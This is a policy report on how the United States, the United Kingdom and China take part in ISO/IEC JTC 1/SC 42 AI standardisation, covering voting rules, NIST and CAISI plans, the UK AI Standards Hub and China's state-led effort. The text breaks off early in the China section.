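# How the United States, the United Kingdom and China take part in IEC and ISO/IEC standards for AI

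## How a country takes part in IEC and SC 42

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes international standards for electrical and electronic technology. It was founded in 1906 and is based in Geneva, and its members are national committees, one per country. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other fields, also with one member per country. Computing did not fit neatly within either organization's field, so in 1987 they formed a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose standards carry both names. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports that the committee has 47 national bodies, more than 4,500 experts and more than 500 standards in development.

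The subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) handles artificial intelligence. JTC 1 decided to create it at a plenary in Vladivostok in October 2017, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its scope is to write AI standards and to advise other ISO and IEC committees that are bringing AI into their fields (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

The United States, the United Kingdom and China organise their participation in IEC and SC 42 differently. American participation relies on industry, and a federal agency coordinates it. The United Kingdom adds a publicly supported hub to bring in a wider range of participants. In China, the state directs the effort. All three work under the same rules, which determine much of what any national effort can achieve.

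ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this definition. NIST coordinates federal work on AI standards. Organisations mostly adopt standards voluntarily.

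Trade is the oldest reason for countries to take part. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a firm whose products already meet those standards can sell abroad without redesigning them. Procurement is another reason. If a purchasing agency's tender requires conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for how an organisation manages its AI, bidders have to meet it even though the standard is voluntary. The third reason is regulation. Legislators tend to write principles and leave the detail to others, and NIST observes that policymakers in the United States and abroad are looking to standards for that detail. Standards and regulation are closely connected in Europe, and in 2022 SC 42 set up a group to consider joint projects with CEN/CENELEC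 JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards in support of the EU's AI Act.

### From an expert to a vote

Each country joins SC 42 through its national body, the one organisation that represents it there. Companies and individuals cannot join. An engineer who wants to shape an AI standard starts in her country's mirror committee, which follows SC 42's work and decides the country's position. The national body can then appoint her to one of SC 42's working groups, where experts draft the standards. When a draft goes out for comment or ballot, the mirror committee discusses it, and the national body submits the country's comments and casts its single vote.

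Since 5 October 2026, a single rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), has governed committee work in ISO, IEC and JTC 1. It replaces the separate supplements that each of them used to keep (ISO, 2026). Experts sit in working groups in a personal capacity, not as national delegates, though they are advised to keep in close contact with the body that appointed them. Working groups decide by consensus and hold no national ballots. A committee may limit the number of experts per country. If it doesn't, a country with twenty experts in a group has many more chances to propose wording than a country with one, though both have the same vote in the national ballots that follow.

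The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the US member of ISO, and the US National Committee, which is part of ANSI, is the IEC member. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's ISO member and runs the British Electrotechnical Committee, which is the UK's IEC member. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is China's member in both organisations. A country that belongs to both does not get a second vote in SC 42. If two bodies from one country want to take part in a joint committee, one of them takes charge and the country sends one delegation.

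A national body does not have to run its mirror committees itself. In the United States these committees are called technical advisory groups, and ANSI (2025) lists the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards as administrator of the one for JTC 1's subcommittee on audio and picture coding. The Directives require a national body to take account of all relevant interests at home, but they largely let each country decide who sits on the mirror committee, who pays for travel and who makes the final decision on the national position. The American, British and Chinese approaches differ on these points.

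Each national body also chooses whether to be a participating member, an observing member or neither. A participating member must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observing member receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings, but only participating members can appoint experts to working groups. A participating member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and it becomes an observing member if it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. A national body that is neither participating nor observing can still vote in the last two ballots on a standard.

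### From proposal to publication

A project's optional preliminary stage lasts up to 24 months, during which a committee studies whether the subject is ready for a standard. After that, the project follows a fixed sequence of stages.

| Stage | Document | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour, and at least five of those in favour nominate experts (four in a committee of 16 or fewer) |
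| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | Comments over 8 to 16 weeks, then consensus among participating members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | A 12-week vote of all national bodies: two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | A six-week vote with the same two tests; no technical changes |
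| Publication | International Standard | Correction of remaining errors, then release within six weeks |

If an enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it skips the approval ballot and goes straight to publication.

Whoever proposes a project should make every effort to supply a first working draft, and also nominates the project leader. So when a country proposes a standard, the discussion starts from its text, quite possibly with its own candidate in charge, and other countries have to suggest changes to that text.

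A project now faces automatic cancellation if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though this limit can be extended once by up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001 would have come close to the limit. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project plan in October 2020, and the standard was published in December 2023.

A draft at the enquiry or approval stage can win the required two-thirds in favour and still fail, because no more than a quarter of the votes may be against it. Suppose 36 participating members vote on an enquiry draft, 26 for and 10 against, and all ten opponents attach technical comments. The votes in favour make up 72%, which is enough, but the votes against make up 28%, so the draft fails.

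Supporters can rescue the draft by persuading one opponent to vote for it or two to abstain. One switched vote makes the count 27 to 9, a negative share of exactly 25%, which passes because the limit is "not more than" a quarter. Abstentions are left out of the count, so one abstention leaves 9 negative votes out of 35 (25.7%), which is still too many, while two leave 8 out of 34 (23.5%). A negative vote without technical comments is also left out, so a country that objects on purely political grounds needs to give a technical reason for its vote to count.

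When only participating members vote, a draft needs 75% support, because the quarter test is stricter than the two-thirds test. The two-thirds test can decide the result when other national bodies also vote. For example, if participating members split 20 to 11 in favour and 14 other national bodies all vote yes, only 11 of the 45 votes are negative, about 24%. The draft still fails, because support among participating members is 64.5%. Other national bodies can therefore help defeat a draft by voting no, but their yes votes cannot make up for a lack of two-thirds support among participating members.

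The same 26 to 10 split would have been enough to start the project. It would also be enough to publish the text as a Technical Specification, a lesser kind of document that needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members voting. After a failed enquiry vote, a text can be converted into a Technical Specification, revised, returned to the committee stage or cancelled. Ten opponents can therefore keep a text from becoming an International Standard, at least for that round, but they may not be able to prevent its publication as a Technical Specification.

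The United States, the United Kingdom and China would together hold three of the 36 votes. Even if all three opposed a draft, they would need seven other countries to join them to stop it. A government that wants influence therefore has to build coalitions or take part earlier, in the drafting.

### What each post can do to a text

Under the formal rules, anyone who holds a post in SC 42, whether as chair, secretariat, convenor, project leader or project editor, must set aside their national position. This does not guarantee neutrality, because each post carries some discretion.

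The chair has no vote and cannot serve as a national delegate in the same committee, but does decide whether a draft has enough consensus to leave the committee stage. The chair makes this decision without a ballot, after consulting the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. If some experts keep objecting, the committee's leadership decides whether they represent an important part of the interests concerned. Even if they do, they cannot veto the draft. The chair can also skip the committee stage, in cooperation with the secretariat and the project leader or convenor. Any two participating members who dispute the chair's decision after an enquiry vote can force a discussion at a meeting, and there is an appeals procedure if that doesn't settle the matter. No one may chair the same committee for more than nine years.

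The secretariat is the national body that administers the committee, and for SC 42 it is ANSI. Most of its power is over pace and procedure. It draws up agendas, prepares committee drafts for circulation, compiles the comments and helps to set priorities and target dates. It nominates the chair, subject to a two-thirds vote in JTC 1, and it can propose new projects. It cannot suppress an unwelcome comment, because the committee has to respond to every comment and national bodies see the responses.

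A convenor runs a working group. The committee appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, with no limit on renewals, so one person can lead work on a subject for a long time. Convenors organise meetings, can invite a guest expert to at most two meetings, and report members who have stopped contributing. They do not choose the group's experts, and they cannot declare a working draft finished while the group still disagrees about it.

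The project editor works most directly on the text but formally has the least freedom. An editor follows the group's instructions in updating the draft and checks it against the drafting rules. The post is now optional, and if the committee leaves it empty, the project leader does the editing. Whoever does the editing still has some influence, because they have to turn instructions such as "clarify this clause" into sentences, and their wording tends to stay unless someone objects. Editorships are therefore worth counting, though the influence they give is limited. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, when SC 42 reappointed the editors of eleven projects in October 2020, four of the projects had a British editor, one had a Chinese editor and none had an American editor.

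### SC 42's growth and the value of a seat

In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members for SC 42, with 6 published standards and 22 in development. By mid-2026 ISO listed 59 SC 42 standards as contributing to the United Nations' development goals. That count may include drafts, but it is still more than twice the 2020 total of 28, which also included standards in development.

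SC 42's links to other organisations and committees must have grown faster than its number of member countries. The number of outside organisations that can attend its meetings and nominate experts rose from 8 to 26 over the same period, and they now include the World Trade Organization and the engineers' association IEEE. The number of other ISO and IEC committees with access to SC 42's documents rose from 30 to 74. More than 35 countries were represented at the April 2026 plenary in Singapore, and over 250 experts attended. These attendance figures don't show that many more countries have joined, since SC 42 already had 47 members of both kinds in 2020.

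Between 2020 and November 2024, SC 42 kept the same five working groups and increased its joint groups with other committees from one to five. Canada supplied the convenor for foundational standards, the United States for data, Ireland for trustworthiness, Japan for use cases and China for computational approaches. Britain supplied both convenors of the joint group with JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee. Ireland's role shows that these posts do not simply follow the size of a country's AI industry.

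Membership is much easier to count than other forms of participation, so it is a tempting indicator. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. It uses 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026, and standards are among the arrangements it considers. An assessment of this kind can easily verify a seat in SC 42. Membership is a reasonable sign of readiness because a participating member has a body that votes and the right to send experts.

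Participating membership is almost no evidence of influence, because any national body can get it by giving notice, and the United States, the United Kingdom and China all hold it alongside dozens of other countries. The World Internet Conference warns against reading its sample of 24 countries as a ranking. It also found that most of them were relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in evaluation and verification, so a country can have the arrangements in place without doing the work. Judging influence requires looking at who proposed a project, who drafted the text, and whose comments changed what SC 42 published.

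## The United States: industry leads and NIST coordinates

The American case for leaving AI standards to industry starts from the fact that few organisations have to follow them. A voluntary standard has an effect only if organisations find it workable enough to adopt, and engineers who build and run AI systems can usually judge that better than officials can. In its 2024 plan, NIST also warns that standards written before the science is mature may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. On this view, the federal government should be "just one among many participants" in a system that the private sector leads.

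NIST accepts that governments with a larger role in their national standards systems have more leverage than the US government to use standards for competition and geopolitical influence. The American approach assumes that broad participation produces better standards, and that better standards will spread without government backing.

### Who does what

ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, casts the American vote in SC 42 and runs its secretariat. The chair, Wael Diab, is also American. JTC 1 appointed him when it created the committee in 2017, and ISO lists him as chair until the end of 2027. He will then have served ten years, and the current Directives allow only nine, so SC 42 will presumably need a new chair. ANSI, as secretariat, will nominate the successor.

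Diab is a vice president at Futurewei Technologies, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The Chinese company Huawei set up Futurewei as its US research arm. A chair has to act neutrally, so Diab's job does not imply anything improper. But it shows that the number of Americans in senior posts is a poor measure of American influence, because in an industry-led system the people in those posts work for companies, whose interests can differ from the US government's.

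INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, a mirror committee run by the standards organisation INCITS, develops the American position. In May 2024, INCITS's *AI* page listed four officers, all from companies: the chair from CertientAI, the vice chair from Google, the secretary from Accenture and the international representative from Microsoft.

NIST coordinates federal agencies' work on AI standards. It chairs the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, which has a working group on AI standards. NIST uses the group to keep agencies informed of each other's work and to help align government and private-sector positions on international standards. But NIST cannot tell the mirror committee how to vote and, like any other participant, has to persuade the companies there.

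NIST also sends its own experts. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST presentation from March 2026, lists the agency's contributions to fourteen SC 42 projects, counting a multi-part series on AI testing as one. The projects cover all five working groups and three of the joint groups. One is an amendment that adds generative AI to SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. NIST marks itself as editor of only one project, a data format for reporting AI incidents. It therefore participates widely but has little formal control over the texts. The list does not show how much of NIST's wording the groups accepted.

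NIST may have more influence through its own guidance, because a working group can borrow from it without NIST having to win a ballot. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use, and some standards now refer to it explicitly. It has also published "crosswalks", which match parts of the framework to other documents, including ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on risk management.

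### Plans for a coordinated effort

Even during the first Trump administration, NIST thought industry needed the government's help with AI standards. In its 2019 plan for federal engagement, it argued that American leadership in AI depends on the government playing an "active and purpose-driven role" in standards, according to Digital Watch's *USA outlines plan for federal engagement in AI standardisation*. NIST recommended that federal agencies engage more deeply and consistently over the long term, build their standards expertise and coordinate better. In March 2022, it reported to Congress on the agencies' progress.

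In his executive order of October 2023, President Biden asked for a plan with a wider reach, and NIST published one in July 2024 as NIST AI 100-5. NIST received 57 comments on the draft. The commenters included the Business Roundtable and trade associations for software, wireless and consumer technology, as well as Control AI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. ANSI (2024) sent a coordinated response on behalf of the standards community.

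The final plan names four outcomes. NIST wants AI standards to be scientifically sound and easy to adopt, to reflect the needs of people around the world, and to come from an open process based on consensus. It also wants the work to strengthen relationships between countries. The plan elsewhere cites American leadership as a reason for companies and others to take part, but not as one of the four outcomes.

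NIST then sorts possible subjects by how urgently the world needs a standard and whether the science can support one.

| NIST's assessment | Examples | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standardization | Terminology, testing methods, the origins of digital content, security, incident response | Some parts of these subjects, such as watermarks and tests in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses |
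| Needed, but requires more scientific work or maturity | Energy use of AI models, checks that a product meets a standard, shared test datasets | Methods of measurement, or the underlying standards on which such checks depend |
| Needed, but requires significant foundational work | Explanations of AI outputs, the division of work between people and AI systems | Evidence about which techniques help, and for what purpose |

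This ranking is probably the part of the plan most useful to SC 42, because a committee can start a project on any subject that gets enough votes, even if researchers don't know how to do what the standard would require. NIST admits that it applied its criteria qualitatively, and it calls for more rigorous ways to judge when a subject is ready for standardization.

The recommended activities fall into three groups: taking part in standards work and the research behind it, bringing in a wider range of people, and seeking agreement with other countries about the role of standards. For example, NIST suggests an AI standards "roadshow" at research conferences, where many experts know little about standards. It also asks the National Science Foundation to encourage people with federal research grants to take part in standards work, and the State Department to bring standards into its talks on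 AI policy.

NIST promised to report to the president within 180 days, by 22 January 2025, on what agencies had done. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January, and it is unclear whether NIST delivered the report.

NIST reissued the plan in April 2025 with "minor editorial updates", according to its catalogue entry. Elham Tabassi, one of the four original authors, is no longer listed. The 2024 entry mentioned steps that agencies would take over the next 180 days, but the summary in the new entry does not. The technical priorities outlasted this follow-up, and NIST was still presenting the same three tiers in March 2026.

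### From leadership to "dominance"

Within days of taking office, Trump issued an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). In keeping with that policy, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI became industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. Its tasks included helping industry develop voluntary standards, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy.

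The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. In a passage on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, it told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The Action Plan asks diplomats to press for a particular kind of result, whereas NIST's 2024 plan had recommended diplomacy mainly to build support for an open process.

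In February 2026 CAISI announced an initiative on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out plans to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, along with open-source protocols and security research. In a 2026 keynote for an ANSI summit, Schlenoff said that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

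CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its current tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards". They also still include helping industry develop voluntary standards. The government has therefore set a national goal and left companies to do most of the work towards it.

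### Zero Drafts

NIST's most direct attempt to shape international texts is a pilot called Zero Drafts. People had repeatedly told the agency that they needed AI standards quickly and that more kinds of experts should help write them. These goals conflict in a committee, because each new participant brings comments that the others have to resolve. In the pilot, NIST therefore consults broadly before the committee starts.

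NIST picks a subject, publishes a concept note or outline, and collects comments in writing and at listening sessions. It then writes a full draft and revises it after more comments. The advanced draft goes to a standards body through the normal procedure. In SC 42, that would mean a national body submitting a proposal with the NIST text as the first working draft. The working group could still rewrite all of it, but starting from an American text that many people had already checked would be a considerable advantage.

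The pilot is meant to save time, but it has moved slowly. NIST offered four subjects: documentation of datasets and models, testing and evaluation, synthetic content, and terms for the parts of an AI system and the people involved. It took up two. In March 2026 it was still turning outlines into text and did not report any submission. Two months later, ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) listed a task group for the draft on testing. If SC 42 took on that draft at the start of 2027, the normal 36-month limit would give it until the start of 2030 to reach the approval stage.

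Zero Drafts also complicate the claim that industry leads, because they give NIST a larger role than that of an ordinary participant. Companies can comment on the text, but NIST chooses the subject and decides what goes into the draft. This arrangement may well be sensible, particularly for testing, where NIST has expertise and no product to sell.

### "Super intelligence" and SC 42's vocabulary

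On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The State Department had already told diplomats in its international organizations bureau to do the same, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026). The day after the order, NIST updated its general page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*.

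The order uses "super intelligence" for everything that federal law already counts as AI, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026), although researchers normally use the word for AI far beyond human ability. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so the term now includes ordinary spam filters in federal documents. Agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

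The order has shown no sign so far of affecting American work in SC 42. It applies to the executive branch, while ANSI, INCITS and the companies on the mirror committee are private. ISO/IEC 22989 defines "artificial intelligence", and SC 42 can change that only through its usual process. NIST's staff are in an awkward position because their agency has to use the term "super intelligence", while the vocabulary standard they contribute to uses "artificial intelligence". If NIST publishes a Zero Draft in the new federal language, someone will have to change the terms before SC 42 can use it.

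Using both "AI" and "super intelligence" is only a nuisance as long as the two terms cover the same systems. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), warns of possible problems if federal terminology diverges from international standards. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted a definition that covered different systems, a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 might have to work out which of its systems an American rule also covered.

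### The price of relying on industry

In the American system, an expert's employer normally pays for the time and travel. NIST contrasts this with countries whose governments fund delegations and host meetings. Its 2024 plan encourages organisations to fund standards work from their own budgets, which is easy for Google or Microsoft but much harder for a small company or a civil society group. The plan proposes training and handbooks for such groups, but its clearest proposal to spend public money on outside participants is foreign aid to help people in partner countries join standards work. In 2025 the government shut down USAID, one of the agencies NIST had in mind for this.

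The cost of participation weakens the case for industry leadership, because NIST's argument depends on broad participation. If only large companies can afford to attend regularly, the American position will tend to reflect what they want. That position may be technically excellent and still leave out the interests of people affected by AI systems.

Companies can also decide that SC 42 is not worth their time. AI products often work without an international standard, and NIST describes most AI standards as following technology already in use. Developers sometimes write protocols for agents outside the formal standards organisations, and the 2026 initiative supports open-source work of this kind. If American companies establish a practice this way, SC 42 may later describe it in a standard, and the United States will have gained influence without having to win a vote. But those companies would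 then have less reason to send their best engineers to SC 42, where other countries could write the rules on risk management and oversight.

A larger public role looks most useful in measurement. NIST counted SC 42's projects in June 2024 and found that only 3 of 28 published documents and 4 of 33 in development focused on measurement. None dealt with measuring the effects of deployed systems on society. Standards for management processes can draw on what companies already do, but a good test needs research to show that it measures the right thing. CAISI evaluates advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers, so it should have experience that SC 42 lacks. Sharing its methods would help the committee without putting the government in charge. Some of those methods may not be ready to standardise, though. In 2024, NIST judged that several kinds of testing, including attacking a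 system to find its weaknesses, might need more study first.

It is harder to see how the aim of "dominance" helps. The United States has only one vote in SC 42, so it needs other countries to trust its drafts. NIST itself wrote in 2024 that a standard must be seen as neutral between nations to be widely adopted. An expert from Germany or South Korea who has read CAISI's task list has reason to distrust even a sound American draft.

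The talk of dominance may be meant mostly for readers in Washington. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST promised to make the United States "preeminent" in AI standards and to combat adversaries' growing influence, but it also repeated that government agencies are one group among many. It encouraged Americans to form coalitions against "ill-founded work", which is ordinary committee politics. It is not known whether the talk of dominance has lost the United States any support in SC 42.

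There is also little evidence on whether industry leadership produces better standards. NIST notes that most standards organisations do not track what happens to a standard after publication. They may know how many copies they sold or which countries adopted the text, but neither measures whether AI systems became safer or easier to trade. NIST wants quantitative estimates of the effects of AI standards, and as an example it cites a study that put the economic impact of the Advanced Encryption Standard at $250 billion over 20 years. NIST, a government agency, led the development of that standard itself, so the example is not evidence of the benefits of industry leadership.

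## The United Kingdom: a public hub to widen participation

Most people with a stake in AI standards have neither the time nor the training to help write them. The American system leaves this problem mainly to employers. The British government has backed the AI Standards Hub, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), to work on it.

*Shaping tomorrow*, the digital standards strategy that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in June 2026, argues that "more voices make better standards." The argument is partly about quality. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool may know of failures that the developer never sees, so a standard should be sounder if the hospital comments before publication. The argument is also about national influence, because training should give BSI a larger number of capable people to appoint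 to SC 42's working groups, where having more people helps.

Newcomers to standards work seem to need training. Interviewees in a 2023 evaluation of the Hub called the standards world "impenetrable" to them, and one complained that standards organisations hand people "very boring documents" with no introduction.

### From strategy to launch

The Hub came out of the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan the government launched in September 2021. In January 2022 the technology minister, Chris Philp, announced a pilot. The UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence* presented it as a way to bring more people into standards work and to put Britain in the lead, now that it had left the European Union. These aims can conflict, because a charity that learns how standards work may use the knowledge to argue against what British companies or ministers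 want.

After consultations, the partners launched the Hub on 12 October 2022, with 108 people attending in person and 916 online. The government provided about £1.3 million in seed funding for the pilot, which ran until March 2023, and the partners contributed staff time and other resources.

### Partners and pillars

The Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, led the pilot. It contributed research on AI's effects on society and dealt with the government on the partners' behalf. BSI contributed its knowledge of how committees write standards. NPL, the national measurement institute, works on problems such as quantifying the uncertainty in an AI system's output. The AI Standards Hub now also lists the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of the companies that test and certify products. This is a sensible addition because the value of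 a certificate for a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 depends on the competence of the company that issues it.

The Hub organises its work into four "pillars".

| Pillar | What it offers | Output in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory | Searchable databases of standards, policies and research | 346 standards, 98 policy documents, 71 publications |
| Community and collaboration | Workshops, webinars and online forums | 13 events with 801 live attendees |
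| Knowledge and training | Online courses and live sessions | 7 e-learning modules |
| Research and analysis | Studies of gaps in standards and of their role in policy | 2 research reports, 16 blog posts |

The total of 346 standards dates from the end of the pilot and includes standards that support AI as well as those written for it. SC 42 had far fewer documents even a year later, so most of the standards the Hub tracks probably come from other committees and organisations. Users can filter the database by stage of development to find standards they still have time to comment on.

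Training in the pilot included a session on the main concepts of transparent and explainable AI and an introduction to measuring uncertainty. The research and blog posts covered subjects such as the role of standards in the EU AI Act. The Hub also set up a forum for British regulators, who had told the partners that they lacked the time to influence standards and didn't understand them well enough. The forum eventually drew 71 people from 25 regulatory bodies.

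### From a workshop to SC 42

BSI, whose committee ART/1 is the British mirror committee for AI, votes in SC 42 and appoints people to its working groups. The Hub can do neither. It can prepare people for SC 42, but they have to join through BSI.

Suppose an engineer at a small medical software company finds a draft on transparency in the Hub's database. She attends a workshop like the one the Hub held during its pilot to inform ISO/IEC standards on transparent and explainable AI. She then submits a comment on the draft to ART/1, as BSI encouraged newcomers to do at some of the pilot's events. ART/1 decides whether to include her comment in the British response. If she wants to do more, she can apply to join ART/1, and BSI can then appoint her to the SC 42 working group, where she can argue for her wording in person.

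Participants need their employers to give them time for standards work, and getting that time may well be a bigger obstacle than a lack of training. The Hub's partners have suggested a fellowship for participants. DSIT's 2026 strategy proposes grants, mentoring and secondments.

During the pilot, the Hub's website had about 15,100 visitors, who created 869 accounts and clicked through 793 times to the BSI site that holds draft standards. The published figures do not include how many people then sent a comment, how many comments ART/1 adopted, or how many people joined the committee.

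British experts were already editing four SC 42 projects in October 2020, two years before the Hub launched, which suggests that BSI had a supply of experienced people. The Hub may help to replace them as they retire, but it would take years to find out.

### The 2023 evaluation

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Oxford Information Labs to evaluate the pilot. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) drew on a survey with 29 responses, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for the partners and DSIT, and the Hub's monitoring reports. DSIT ran the survey and the interviews, so the Hub's sponsor collected much of the evidence about its own project.

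In the best-known finding, nearly 70% of respondents agreed that the Hub was already supporting the UK AI community in influencing and engaging on standards. Only 25 people answered that question, on a scale from 1 to 10, and 17 of them (68%) gave a score of 6 or more. Taylor and colleagues call these people "promoters", though in customer surveys the term normally applies only to scores of 9 and 10.

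The other percentages come from equally few people. About 67% (16 of 24) agreed that the Hub was helping to give the country an internationally recognised voice in AI standards. The evaluation also gives a figure of 56% of 25 people for a statement with the same wording, which presumably belongs to one of the survey's similar questions, about influence on markets and on policy. The government nonetheless announced that the Hub had "helped the UK have an internationally recognized voice", according to MLex's *UK's AI Standards Hub shown to be having global influence, government says*.

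Taylor and colleagues describe the results more cautiously than the announcement does. They note that respondents made up 3.34% of account holders, that a few answers could change the percentages a lot, and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply.

The survey's main limitation is that it measured how supported participants felt, not their influence on the texts of standards, and a larger sample would not have fixed this. Someone can leave a workshop feeling much better prepared and never change a clause. The survey is better evidence on awareness, where the Hub achieved a decent result for six months' work. Most respondents said that their understanding of technical standards had been limited or partial before they found the Hub, and interviewees praised it as a clear guide to a confusing field.

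The Hub's partners reported that few civil society groups were involved, that interest was concentrated around London, and that discussions were hard to turn into joint projects. Participants also knew less than the partners about the Hub's international work, and weren't sure whether they were supposed to take part in international committees themselves. This is a serious gap because the Hub exists partly to get them onto those committees.

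The partners also said that uncertainty about funding beyond the six-month pilot had kept them from making long-term plans. They wanted DSIT to keep contributing, while DSIT wanted them to take full ownership and find other funding. Taylor and colleagues recommended spending the next six months on a plan for the following two to three years. They also warned that charging users might force the Hub to change its strategy. It probably would, because the Hub most wants to reach small firms and charities, which are the least able to pay.

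### The Hub in late 2026

The Hub continued after its pilot and has become more international. It held its first global summit in London in March 2025 and a second in Glasgow in March 2026, with partners including the OECD and the UN human rights office. Speakers in Glasgow included the IEC's deputy secretary-general, the chair of the European committee CEN/CENELEC JTC 21, a NIST computer scientist and the editor of an SC 42 specification on testing advanced language models. In-person attendance was by invitation, but anyone could watch online. The Hub's *Events* page also lists a UK Digital Standards Summit.

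The trade association techUK argues that the Hub puts Britain in a strong position to convene and lead international work. The Glasgow summit makes the claim about convening plausible. But its speakers already had their own routes into standards committees, so its success doesn't show that the Hub is bringing in new people.

Some of the Hub's routine work has slowed. It sent 17 newsletters in about its first six months, up to April 2023, but its *Newsletters* page lists only six between February 2025 and June 2026.

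The Hub's leadership has become less settled. Florian Ostmann, who led the Hub's work at the Turing, has moved to the London School of Economics. At the time of the Glasgow summit, a research manager at the Turing was supporting the Hub's development alongside other duties.

The Turing is changing direction. In April 2026 its main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), published a review that found the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. Retail Times' *UK needs new AI capabilities* (2026) describes five goals for national resilience that the Turing proposed in November. Two weeks later, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'*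 (2026) reported "positive progress" after some critics had called for the institute to close.

The Turing's new mission allows work on AI security standards. It gives the institute less reason to help a consumer group comment on a draft standard about bias, although that is closer to the Hub's original purpose. BSI and NPL could do more of that work, but they would need money and staff for it.

It is unclear how much the government now pays towards the Hub, or which department will be responsible for it. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, weeks after the department named the Hub in its new strategy as a way to remove barriers to participation. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and science and innovation to an enlarged business department, but does not mention the Hub or technical standards.

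Measurement has firmer funding. NPL is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement to help companies and researchers develop ways to check AI systems. Find a Tender, the government's procurement service, lists a contract for the centre worth £10.5 million before VAT, running from April 2026 to March 2030. That is about £2.6 million a year, roughly the same rate as the government's funding for the Hub's pilot, but for four years instead of six months. The centre might also do more for SC 42's texts than another training course would, because the committee has few standards on measurement and NPL could supply tested methods.

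### Whether training leads to influence

The clearest recent example of British influence on an AI standard is EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It comes from outside SC 42, from ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital services. DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre contributed heavily to the standard, which draws on a British government code of practice. The Hub held a consultation session on the draft.

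In this case the government started with its own code, and the Hub let others comment on it. The consultation may have improved the standard, but the British influence came mainly from the code. The same method could work in SC 42 if BSI proposed a project with a British text as its first draft.

The Hub's training may still be useful. Someone has to defend a draft through years of comments, and it helps if that person has learned how committees work. But the effect is slow, and nobody has measured it.

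BSI could start with SC 42's responses to British comments, which it already receives. It could compare how often the committee accepts comments that began in a Hub workshop with how often it accepts those from established members of ART/1. DSIT promised in its strategy to monitor British participation and report publicly each year. If whichever department takes over this work counts only participants, its reports will have the same weakness as the 2023 survey.

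## China: the state organises participation and seeks leading roles

Chinese officials present international AI standards as a way to share what China has learned from using AI on a large scale. Sun Wei, of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the ministry-level body responsible for standards policy, made this case at a press conference in November 2026. Sun argued that Chinese companies use AI in manufacturing, logistics, water supply and the running of cities, so they should encounter many practical problems early, and that a standard recording what worked would save other countries from starting again. SAMR calls the resulting standards "global public goods", according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

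The argument applies best to countries that cannot afford to develop standards themselves. In its July 2025 action plan for AI governance, the Chinese government offered developing countries help with infrastructure and training and backed ISO and the IEC as places to agree on standards, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

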